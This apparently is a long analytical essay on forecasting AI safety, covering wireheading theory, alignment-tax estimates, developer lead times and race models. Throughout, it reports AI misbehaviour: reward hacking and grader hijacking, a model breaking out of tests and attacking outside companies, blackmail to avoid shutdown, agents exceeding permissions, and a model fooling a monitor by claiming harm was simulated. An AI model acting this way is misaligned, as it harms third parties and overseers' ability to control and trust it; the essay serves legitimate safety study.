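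Recreating the situation afterwards was also difficult. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. A safe test can't include real victims, so researchers can't be sure how the same models would behave toward them.

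### How well the older predictions fit

The general worry behind the AIXI results has proved justified, since agents exploit the gap between what their designers want and what the designers measure, even when the instructions forbid it. But Vaid's agents exploited a bad test, whereas an agent in a delusion box fakes its own inputs, which is a form of wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking and explains that developers can reduce ordinary reward hacking by writing better tests, but to prevent wireheading they must keep the agent away from whatever does the measuring.

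Another difference is when the agents receive reward. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, pointed out that the delusion box matches the rat experiment exactly only for agents that receive a reward signal. Language models normally receive one only during training. Vaid's agents had already finished training, so they gained nothing by cheating, yet a third of those that saw a cheat rejected still cheated afterwards. An agent that cared only about acceptance would have had little reason to copy rejected work.

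The closest match to Dewey's prediction comes from *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, stole login details, attacked outside companies to get an answer key and tried to hijack the program that graded it. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the same model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

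Ring and Orseau's result about survival assumes an agent that adds up its reward over a long period and must survive to collect it. Qi and colleagues found no sign that their trained model wanted to preserve itself. The model appeared to seek reward only within its current task, so it had nothing to gain from outlasting the task, and the theorem's conclusion didn't carry over to it. Other models have acted to save themselves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. That behaviour looks like what the theorem predicts, but it doesn't show that the models wanted to go on collecting reward.

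The AIXI results assume an agent that seeks reward, and researchers can now measure how far a model does this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. The first copy's documents say that the programs that grade AI models prefer code in style A and that the company's leaders prefer style B. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. If the first copy uses style A 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the model favours the grader's preference by 50 percentage points.

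Researchers measured how strongly successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from before its safety training, favoured a grader over other authorities. This gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the model showed almost no preference between the other authorities. In a separate model that researchers had trained to cheat, the gap for one coding style was 86 points, up from 33 before that training. A late version of one model, asked for a random odd number, returned 4 because a stray note suggested that a grader wanted even numbers. So reward-seeking is a matter of degree, and the AIXI results may become more relevant as developers use more reinforcement learning.

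Some behaviour seen in language models has no counterpart in the older theory. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, quotes Anthropic's finding that when a model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it also began considering malicious goals and sabotaging research at the same moment. Describing the cheating as acceptable during training removed the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to cheat. The description would make no difference to AIXI, because it wouldn't change the reward. It may matter to language models because they learn from human writing, in which cheats are often bad people in other ways.

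### What did not carry over

The assumption of an explicit utility function most obviously fails to carry over. Hibbard expected designers to write one, and two of his three conditions depend on it. Developers of language models don't write one, and nobody can inspect a finished model and read off its goals. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wanted programmers to place friendliness at the top of a goal hierarchy, with every lesser goal drawing its importance from it. Today's leading models also have no such hierarchy for a programmer to edit.

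AIXI's perfect reasoning didn't carry over either. AIXI weighs evidence by the rules of probability and can't believe something just because it is convenient. A theorist who used it to predict the behaviour of Mythos 5 might have foreseen an agent that didn't care about harm, but not one that kept insisting the harm was imaginary. Such reasoning can also undermine safety measures. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI that reads other models' records, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning from the records, the monitor flagged about half.

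That failure also counts against part of Shah and colleagues' plan, which relies heavily on monitoring. Their categories fit the incident awkwardly too. They separate misalignment, in which an AI knowingly goes against its developer's wishes, from mistakes, in which it doesn't realise that it is doing harm. Mythos 5 may have been somewhere between the two, although they define knowledge broadly enough to count many such cases as misalignment. They were unlucky to leave out harms from many interacting AIs, since agents quickly began working in teams. But they advised developers to treat a model as an untrusted insider and restrict its access, and proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic's new monitors, which stop a model as it acts, also reliably caught the same behaviour when the company tested them. The first assumption has held so far, since the leading laboratories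 are still expanding reinforcement learning.

Hibbard was right that advanced agents would learn their own models of the world, because no programmer could write one in advance. His hope that designers could match a description to something inside the learned model no longer looks fanciful, although finding an idea in a model is still far from making the model pursue it. Vaid, for example, trained a simple detector on the internal activity of a small open model to recognise the idea that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35.

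### Byrnes and the car in the rain

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes makes a more general objection to relying on stand-ins. His former colleagues at an engineering firm built a sensor and its electronics for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They couldn't test the device there, but it worked the first time. They knew exactly what it had to do and what conditions it would meet. They could calculate its performance from the properties of its parts, and they designed tests to produce large amounts of data that might show their calculations were wrong.

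Nobody can yet do this for an AGI. Byrnes imagines one that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AGI would be valuable because it could invent one, but it would have to behave well the first time it could take power permanently. Byrnes concludes that engineers need to understand an AGI's motives as deeply as his colleagues understood their sensor, and he says he doesn't know how they could gain that understanding.

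He thinks gradual progress doesn't solve this problem, which puts him at odds with Shah and colleagues, because however slowly AI improves, a safe test will differ greatly from a world with millions of fast, cooperating AGIs. He compares gradual testing to setting off a nuclear weapon at a tenth of full power, then at two tenths, to see whether the atmosphere catches fire. The comparison is a little unfair, because a series of tests can reveal a trend, and Shah and colleagues expect to see dangerous abilities developing before they are complete. But a trend in abilities doesn't show how a system will use them once nobody can stop it.

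Several commenters disagreed with Byrnes. One proposed aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate at resisting certain kinds of attack. Byrnes answered that this is like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour when people will drive it fast in cold rain. He granted that language models can be reliable in familiar situations but said they are much less robust in strange ones. He also pointed out that years of work haven't produced a model that nobody can trick into breaking its rules.

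Another commenter suggested that if 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre are trustworthy, engineers can use them to catch the bad ones, just as they use redundancy to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. If each AI has a 0.1% chance of approving a harmful plan and three must approve it independently, the chance of failure is one in a billion. But if they share a flaw that makes all of them approve one harmful plan in 2,000, adding more AIs will never bring the risk below one in 2,000. Vaid's agents were far from independent, since most of them copied an accepted cheat. Honest agents did help when they spoke up before anything had marked the cheat as accepted. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

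Others argued that designers only need to specify what an AGI must not do, and that the law already provides a long list. Byrnes replied that a clever AGI that follows the letter of a list will find loopholes, and that for one that follows its spirit, "Don't do bad things" would be enough. He added that nobody knows how to build an AGI that reliably does either. A commenter also observed that companies write long specifications for today's chatbots with some success, but Byrnes expects the most dangerous systems to be something other than chatbots.

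The most promising reply was that any AGI will need electricity and computing hardware, even though nobody can predict everything it will do. Engineers could therefore build a switch that cuts the power to its data centre and test the switch thoroughly now. This approach resembles exploratory engineering in Feynman's sense because it depends on facts that hold for every computer. The switch is useful only if somebody recognises when to press it and the AGI hasn't already copied itself elsewhere.

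### Scoring predictions across a change of design

The AIXI results and DeepMind's plan have both had some success, but a match is easy to find once the outcome is known. Researchers could settle much of the dispute by writing down predictions before a major change in how developers build AI and scoring them afterwards. Byrnes expects one such change, from language models to systems that keep learning throughout their working lives. The 2011 results also came before a major change, but they had no dates or probabilities attached, so someone could score "agents will tamper with their rewards" as true because of Qi and colleagues' model, or as false because most released models rarely try.

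A usable prediction would name a test and a number, for example that the new system will attack its own grader in more than 10% of the cases where it can. Forecasters would give each prediction a probability p, and judges would then calculate the Brier score

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Distinguishing a method that is right 70% of the time from coin-flipping would take about 40 independent predictions, so a few striking successes on either side prove little.

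The forecasters should include theorists who work from idealised models, researchers who extrapolate from current systems, and people who do neither, to provide a baseline. Much of the experimental setup already exists, so researchers could repeat Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's simulated security exercise and Højmark and colleagues' measurement on the new system within weeks of getting access. The most informative predictions would be those on which the first two groups disagree. Shah and colleagues' approach implies that a monitor which catches 95% of bad actions by one generation of models should still work fairly well on the next, as long as developers keep the same basic methods. Byrnes would expect it to fail when the system meets conditions unlike those of the tests, even if the methods haven't changed.

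Such a contest could not safely test the case that worries Byrnes most, in which an AGI has a real opportunity to seize power. Forecasters could only show that their methods had predicted behaviour correctly through earlier, smaller changes. The more of these changes the methods had handled, the more reason developers would have to trust them in this case.

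## Can the cost of a safe design be estimated in advance?

A developer who knew exactly how an AGI would behave would still have to decide whether the safe version was worth the extra money, development time and computing power, and the lost performance. Safety researchers call all of these the alignment tax, as markovial points out in *Alignment Tax*.

If there is no tax, the safe system works as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. If the tax is total, making the system safe destroys all its usefulness, so developers must choose between an unsafe AI and no AI. markovial expects the tax to fall somewhere between these extremes, which rules out very little.

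In a 2020 talk, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. Companies and governments can pay it by accepting the extra cost and holding a system back until it is aligned. Researchers can reduce it by advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. A government that wants companies to pay the tax needs a rough idea of its size, but a researcher who wants to reduce it may only need to know which of two designs would cost less.

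Christiano had explained earlier, in *Directions and desiderata for AI control*, why the amount of lost efficiency matters. If safe methods make AI much less efficient, it isn't enough for one developer to adopt them, because the most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the most risk. Governments could require everyone to use the safe methods, but he thought this would be hard within one country and harder between countries, since a cautious country might fall behind a reckless one. He expected society to accept some loss of efficiency, but argued that each increase makes the necessary agreement harder to reach. He later added that if the leading developers care about safety, they might survive a disadvantage roughly as large as their lead.

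### Performance, cost and date

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes three ways a safe design can be competitive. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if developers can finish it at about the same time. Fox and Sotala's fear that a less careful team would finish first was about date-competitiveness.

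Whether cost, performance or completion date matters most depends on how AI develops. Kokotajlo sketches three possibilities, without claiming that they are the most likely. In "FOOM", one laboratory's system improves so fast that its owner gains control of the future. A rival whose system has double the ability at half the cost still loses if it finishes 100 days later. In a "Gradual Economic Takeover", billions of AGIs come to dominate the economy over several decades and the most popular designs shape the future, so cost and performance matter far more than date. In a "Final Conflict", powerful factions compete for almost a decade through propaganda, alliances and other manoeuvres, so each wants the most capable AI advisers and cares much less about their cost.

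Kokotajlo then rates three safety proposals, and describes the ratings as "mere hot takes":

| Proposal | Performance | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning: train the most advanced AIs to have human values | Very competitive | Fairly competitive | Not very competitive |
| Iterated distillation and amplification: train AIs to imitate people, then make them more powerful while keeping them aligned | Less competitive | Less competitive | Fairly competitive |
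| Impact regularisation: make AIs avoid having large effects on the world | Depends on the task | Competitive | Fairly competitive |

Value learning would suit the gradual takeover, because developers would have time to get it right. Iterated distillation and amplification might be good enough for FOOM, where a system only has to be able to start improving itself and the leading project could attract the investment to cover the extra cost. Impact regularisation could do well in an ordinary economy but badly in the final conflict, because an adviser to a world leader has to have an impact to be useful.

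So a single figure for the tax can mislead. A design that costs 30% more to run but arrives on time might be adequate in one future and hopeless in another. Kokotajlo also worries that in a long contest over cost and performance, AIs that compromise on ethics would slowly displace those that don't. A contest decided only by who finishes first is dangerous too, because alignment takes time. Kokotajlo therefore suggests hoping for something in between.

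Prices in 2026 show why a forecaster should keep the three kinds apart. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched in September, at about 15% of the cost per task. A safety measure that adds 20% to running costs looks minor next to a fall of 85% in about two months, but a buyer comparing two models on the same day would still notice it, because rivals' costs fall too.

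### How much delay a lead can cover

Safety work can use up a developer's lead over a rival. Suppose a project would take 18 months without safety work, and the safety work adds 12% to that time. The delay is 0.12 × 18 ≈ 2.2 months. A developer with a three-month lead would still finish more than three weeks before its rival, but one with a one-month lead would finish about five weeks after it.

More generally, if safety work adds a fraction t to a project of T months, the developer stays ahead of a rival L months behind only if

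t × T < L

An 18-month project can take on a tax of at most about 17% without losing a three-month lead, or under 6% without losing a one-month lead. Only work that delays the rest of the project counts towards t. If one team can write a monitoring program while another trains the model, the program may be expensive without delaying the project.

Past estimates fall on both sides of these limits. In 2001, Yudkowsky guessed that safety would add at most a tenth to the programming. For an 18-month project, that would mean a delay of at most 1.8 months, if time grew in proportion to labour. In a 2017 essay, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, he expected alignment to add at least two years or 50%, whichever was less, which would be at least nine months for the same project.

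Analysts can measure the lead more directly than the tax. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on a common index and counted back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

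These gaps can change suddenly. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew each day because nobody released a better open-weight model. A company that planned around a three-month lead could lose a month of it overnight when the next better model appeared. The gaps Raschka found at earlier releases included 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

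The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the ability being measured. The summaries in *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, give an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. The lag on cybersecurity was longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored where the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of four to seven months on the institute's own cybersecurity tests in summer 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

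A closed developer's nearest rival is usually another closed developer, and that gap is smaller. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI equates 8 points with a lag of about four months, so a 5-point lead is roughly two and a half months.

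That lead did not last. By 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second only to Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes them as the top two models on Epoch AI's index. Using Epoch AI's data, Globaia counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record has passed from one laboratory to another, or about once every four months.

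Released models may not show how far ahead a developer is. Wissner-Gross (2026), in *Welcome to December 6, 2026*, relays an estimate that Anthropic's internal models are about 1.7 months ahead of its public ones, and another, based on how well models predict text, that Anthropic is about two months ahead of OpenAI. Both estimates come from social media posts, so they are weak evidence. If they are roughly right, the 2.2-month delay in the example would use up the whole lead. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks, and even that delay would use up most of the lead.

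Losing the lead matters most if the rival is less safe. In a 2026 evaluation, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks testers gave it (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). The model was only a few months behind leading closed models on such tasks.

### When a team has to rebuild

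A figure like 12% assumes that the safety work goes roughly to plan. In July 2017 Nate Soares of MIRI listed 17 kinds of discovery that could prevent this, and later published the list as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He imagined a company, DeepAI, that had pushed towards AGI as fast as it could with large neural networks and reinforcement learning. If DeepAI were reckless, it could within a year have a system that repeatedly improved itself. Soares asked what DeepAI might learn that would force it to redesign or retrain large parts of its system.

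The company DeepAI might want an alarm that goes off when its AI has dangerous thoughts, and then find that nobody can read those thoughts or that they are scattered across many components. Forbidding the AI to think about deceiving people might destroy its ability to ask its programmers useful questions. Blocking thoughts about geopolitics might stop it from thinking at all, because an essential component had been using imaginary political problems to manage its resources. Outsiders might be able to trick the AI into revealing its secrets, and fixing this could take months. DeepAI might also realise that its whole plan needed the AI to model human psychology in more depth than was safe, and have to choose another plan.

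Soares gave no probabilities, but invented ones show how such a list affects an estimate. If each of the 17 problems had an independent 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95¹⁷ = 0.58

A team that budgeted 2.2 months for planned safety work and ignored rebuilding would then be wrong more often than not. The problems probably aren't independent, since a system with unreadable thoughts would have several at once. This dependence makes a trouble-free project more likely but makes the bad projects worse.

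Soares warned against treating the list as complete, because he had written down the first things that came to mind. He also thought the real difficulty would come earlier. A team might see signs that its system wanted to kill everyone and have no idea how to change that. In that case, no number of extra months would make that design safe.

Some of Soares's examples resemble problems developers have since had. Anthropic's monitor missed most of Mythos 5's harmful actions because it relied on the model's description of everything as simulated, and people still trick leading models into breaking their rules. But developers have mostly dealt with such faults by adding safeguards and releasing new versions, without rebuilding the system from scratch. Soares could be right about the faults and still overestimate the delay, or developers could be skipping work that an AGI would require.

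Ordinary software projects provide a rough base rate. In 2011 Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported in the *Harvard Business Review* on 1,471 large computing projects. The average project cost 27% more than planned, but about one in six overran by an average of 200% in cost and nearly 70% in time. None of these projects was an AGI, but the results suggest that forecasters should estimate the chance of an extreme overrun as well as the typical cost.

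### Tools and agents

The predictions from one early debate about the cost of a safe design can now be checked. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool works out which action would best achieve a goal and explains the result to a person, who decides what to do, whereas an agent carries out the action itself. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought that AGI would more naturally start out as a tool, and that a tool would be much safer.

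In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. People are slow, so a system that waits for them to approve every step loses business to one that doesn't, as in high-speed trading. Agents would also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, which calculations to spend more effort on and which other programs to use. In Kokotajlo's terms, Branwen expected tools to be uncompetitive on both cost and performance. Users would therefore have a constant incentive to turn their tools into agents.

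Eric Drexler, who had earlier coined the term "exploratory engineering", described another possibility in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected developers to automate their research gradually and produce many AI services, each with a limited task, including some that build new services. Together, these services could do everything people wanted from an AGI, so nobody would need a single agent pursuing its own long-term goals, though some people might still build one.

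By 2026 the leading companies were selling AI agents. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records and tests software by itself. On a benchmark of computer tasks it scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Epoch AI estimates that up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

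Branwen's prediction has been the most accurate. Companies did give their models the power to act, largely because customers wanted work done without supervising every step, and reinforcement learning did become an important way to make models more capable. But he didn't say when this would happen or how large the advantage would be, and the models first acquired most of their knowledge by predicting human-written text, without choosing their own data.

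Karnofsky was right that tools would come before agents. The chatbots that became popular from late 2022 mostly answered questions and left people to act on the answers, and capable agents came afterwards. He had considered the argument that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but didn't think it was enough to save the institute's position. However, he overestimated how much work it would take to turn a tool into an agent. The same language model can be a tool in one program and an agent in another that lets it click and type.

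Drexler was right that people would mostly use AI for limited jobs, and that AI would take over AI research piece by piece. Completing a tax form, for example, is a job that ends when the form is complete. But the services are less separate than he expected, since one general model can fill in the form, design a circuit board and test a website. The agents that attacked outside companies in 2026 had also been given limited jobs, and they went beyond them.

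Branwen could identify a type of safe design that would carry a heavy tax, even without an AGI design, because the tax came from people's slowness, which was already well known. A funder could have used his argument in 2016 to decide against relying on AIs that never act, unless a law required everyone to use them. The argument would not have helped anyone choose between two designs for safe agents.

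### Taxes that researchers have measured

Researchers have also measured the tax on existing models. In 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, using examples and human ratings of its answers. The two main training stages took about 65 units of computation, compared with 3,640 for the original model, an increase of less than 2%. The trained model got worse at some tasks, such as translation and reading comprehension, but mixing in some of the original training data reduced the loss.

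Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* found the same year that the tax depends on the size of the model. Similar training made small models noticeably worse at standard language tests, but models with 13 billion or more parameters did as well or better. Someone who had measured only the small models would have wrongly predicted a loss for the larger ones. This is a serious problem for forecasts that use a stand-in design.

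In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that safety training reduced performance much more in a model trained to reason at length. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on two sets of examples of safe behaviour, then tested it on mathematics, science and harmful requests. Before the safety training, it gave harmful answers to about 60% of the harmful requests.

| Safety training | Harmful answers | Average loss of accuracy on the reasoning tests |
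|---|---|---|
| None | About 60% | None |
| Examples that reason at length before answering | About 31% | About 7 percentage points |
| Examples that refuse almost at once | Under 1% | About 31 percentage points |

Any estimate of the tax has to specify the level of safety achieved, because the table shows that the tax depends on it. Halving the harmful answers caused a fairly small loss of accuracy, but removing nearly all of them caused a loss more than four times as large. These results come from only two sets of examples, and a better method might achieve the same safety with a smaller loss.

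Anthropic's work on "constitutional classifiers" shows how quickly researchers can find a better method. The classifiers are additional AI models that check what users ask and what the main model replies, and stop exchanges about topics such as chemical weapons. In early 2025 Anthropic tested them on 10,000 artificial attempts to trick Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary conversations it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

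In January 2026 Anthropic described a version that needs less computation. A small program examines the model's internal activity in every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. The company reported about 1% extra computation and refusals on 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Using the 2025 figure as a forecast for 2026 would have overestimated the extra computation by a factor of more than 20.

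That drop supports Christiano's idea of reducing the tax, and suggests that early measurements of a running cost are often closer to the maximum than to the final cost. But these classifiers protect against people who misuse a model. The cost of giving an AGI good motives could change quite differently over time, especially if nobody knows how to do it.

### Can safety pay for itself?

Some alignment researchers think the alignment tax could be negative, meaning that making a system safer also makes it more useful. They point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This training made GPT-4 less harmful and far more useful than the raw model, and every leading company adopted some version of it because customers preferred the result. They also cite OpenAI's o1 models, which reason step by step, do better on hard problems and resist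 attempts to trick them. If a future technique were both very safe and very useful, even a developer with no interest in safety would have to adopt it.

More recently, OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, whereas the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI changed a great deal between the two models, so the comparison can't show whether safety improved performance, reduced it or had no effect.

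Critics reply that the cost of creating a model differs from the cost of running it. If people are already rating answers for usefulness, asking them to consider harm at the same time may add almost no work, and separating the two might even take more. The tax on creation could therefore be zero or negative. The tax on running the model is positive because it refuses some requests that users would have paid for, and each action takes slightly longer if the model first evaluates the ethical consequences.

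Either the training cost or the running cost can be larger, depending on how much people use the system. If a safety technique saves $10 million in training but adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each task, the saving disappears after 10 billion tasks. At Epoch AI's upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents, the agents would reach that total after little more than five tasks each.

Other critics say the optimists are making the wrong comparison. A technique can improve today's models while the easiest safe AGI remains much harder to build than the easiest dangerous one, and the outcome of the race depends on that difference in difficulty. A technique that improves performance also has a cost if spending the same money elsewhere would have improved performance more. Training on human ratings removes only the bad behaviour that raters can recognise, so it may seem to cost little because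 it doesn't address the hardest problems. Supporters of the negative tax accept much of this, but think techniques that improve both safety and performance are still worth looking for, because companies will adopt them without being forced to.

### Comparing forecasts with the final bill

These measurements show the costs of particular safety measures after they were built. To test whether anyone can predict such costs, forecasters would have to record their estimates before a developer starts work on a measure. Each estimate should specify a level of protection, such as stopping 95% of a given kind of attack, and give separate figures for extra months, extra computation and lost performance. Developers would then publish the actual figures.

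Since a cost of 2% and a cost of 4% differ as much in proportion as 20% and 40%, judges could score the size of each error by

|ln(forecast ÷ actual)|

A perfect forecast scores 0, and one off by a factor of two scores 0.69. Forecasters should have to beat a simple rule, such as assuming that the next measure will cost the same as the last. That rule would have scored about 3.2 on the move from Anthropic's first classifiers to the cheaper version.

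Developers can measure running costs by turning a safeguard on and off. They can measure lost performance by training two copies of a smaller model, one with the safety work and one without, though Anthropic's 2022 results show that the loss may change with model size. Delay is the hardest to measure because nobody builds the same frontier model twice. Developers could record every week in which safety work held up the rest of a project, including any weeks spent on necessary rebuilding. Without that record, a forecaster could score well on routine measures but fail to predict delays, which matter most.

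Even rough forecasts would be useful. A developer with an 18-month project and a three-month lead stays ahead if safety work adds less than about 17% to the project's length. If forecasts are accurate to within a factor of two, an estimate of 5% is safely below that limit and an estimate of 50% is safely above it. An estimate of 12% could mean anything from 6% to 24%, so the developer would need a longer lead, a design that requires less safety work or an agreement with its rivals before relying on that estimate.

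## Can developers' incentives be predicted?

A developer's willingness to accept a 12% delay for safety depends partly on what it expects to lose by finishing second. Bill Hibbard predicted in 2003 that rich organisations would build AI for their own ends, but he had no way to calculate how much competition would reduce safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and the model includes nothing about how the AI works.

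### How teams trade safety for speed

The race model uses five symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ |
| μ | How much capability matters compared with cutting corners |
| s | A team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

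Each team's score is its capability c minus its safety level s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. When μ, the range of possible capabilities, is large, talent and resources mostly decide the race, so a team gains very little by skimping on safety.

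Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose both begin with total safety. If one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. A win is worth s to it, so it gains 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Against that, it adds a 0.01 risk of disaster to the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, which costs it 0.005. Cutting safety therefore pays, and the rival has the same reason to do it. Both keep cutting until the gain has shrunk to the size of the cost:

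0.01 × s = 0.005, so s = 0.5

The chance of disaster is then 50%. Both teams would have been better off if they had stayed at total safety, but neither could gain by returning to it alone. For any number of teams with no information, the equilibrium is

s = μ / (e × n)

or total safety if that comes to more than 1.

The result changes if each of the two teams knows its own capability. A weak team then knows that it can win only by reducing safety, and each team sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team always wins. Its capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third, and the risk of disaster rises to 67%.

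If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the leader chooses a safety of 0.8. The second team could then win with a safety of just under 0.5, and when e = 1 it prefers a 50% chance of success to letting its rival succeed. To remove the second team's reason to compete, the leader has to cut its safety to its lead divided by e, which here is 0.3. This closely resembles the rule in the previous section that a developer can delay only for as long as its lead time.

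The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| n | e | μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. The last two rows show that the risk can be higher when teams know only their own capabilities or when they know everyone's, depending on e and μ. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capabilities and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

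### Which assumptions carry the results

Some of these conclusions can be reached without knowing the design. Less enmity between teams reduces risk whatever they are building, as long as working safely slows them down and finishing first matters. Under the same conditions, it also helps to build trust between groups or merge them into joint projects.

The size of the risk is harder to predict because it depends on μ, which Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines. They suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. A funder could do that before a safe design exists, but would need some idea of how the approaches differ in this respect.

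The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit. If it instead reduces speed by k units, the equilibrium with no information becomes μ / (k × e × n). With two teams and e and μ both at 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 raises s from 0.5 to 1 and eliminates the risk. Here k represents the alignment tax, and a modest reduction in it can have a large effect on what developers choose.

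A more worrying assumption is that teams know how dangerous their own shortcuts are. Suppose both teams in the example believe the risk of disaster is half its true size. Lowering safety by 0.01 then seems to lose them only 0.0025, while the apparent gain never falls below 0.005. They keep lowering safety until no precautions remain and disaster is certain, which is twice the risk they would run if they judged it correctly.

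Finally, in the model the race happens once, the winner takes everything, and no customer, court or government intervenes. These assumptions fit a hard takeoff better than the AI industry of 2026, in which the same companies compete every few months and have to sell what they build. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that developers were close to the no-information case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers now compare their AI models on public tests within days of release, which has moved them towards the more dangerous columns of the table.

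### Rules, norms and motives

The race model treats a team's wishes as fixed numbers. The risk researcher Seth Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, was more interested in changing them. He distinguished extrinsic measures, which are rules and rewards that push researchers towards beneficial designs even if they don't want to build them, from intrinsic measures, which make researchers want to build such designs. Hibbard's inspectors and certified chips were extrinsic measures, as is a law that requires developers to publish safety plans.

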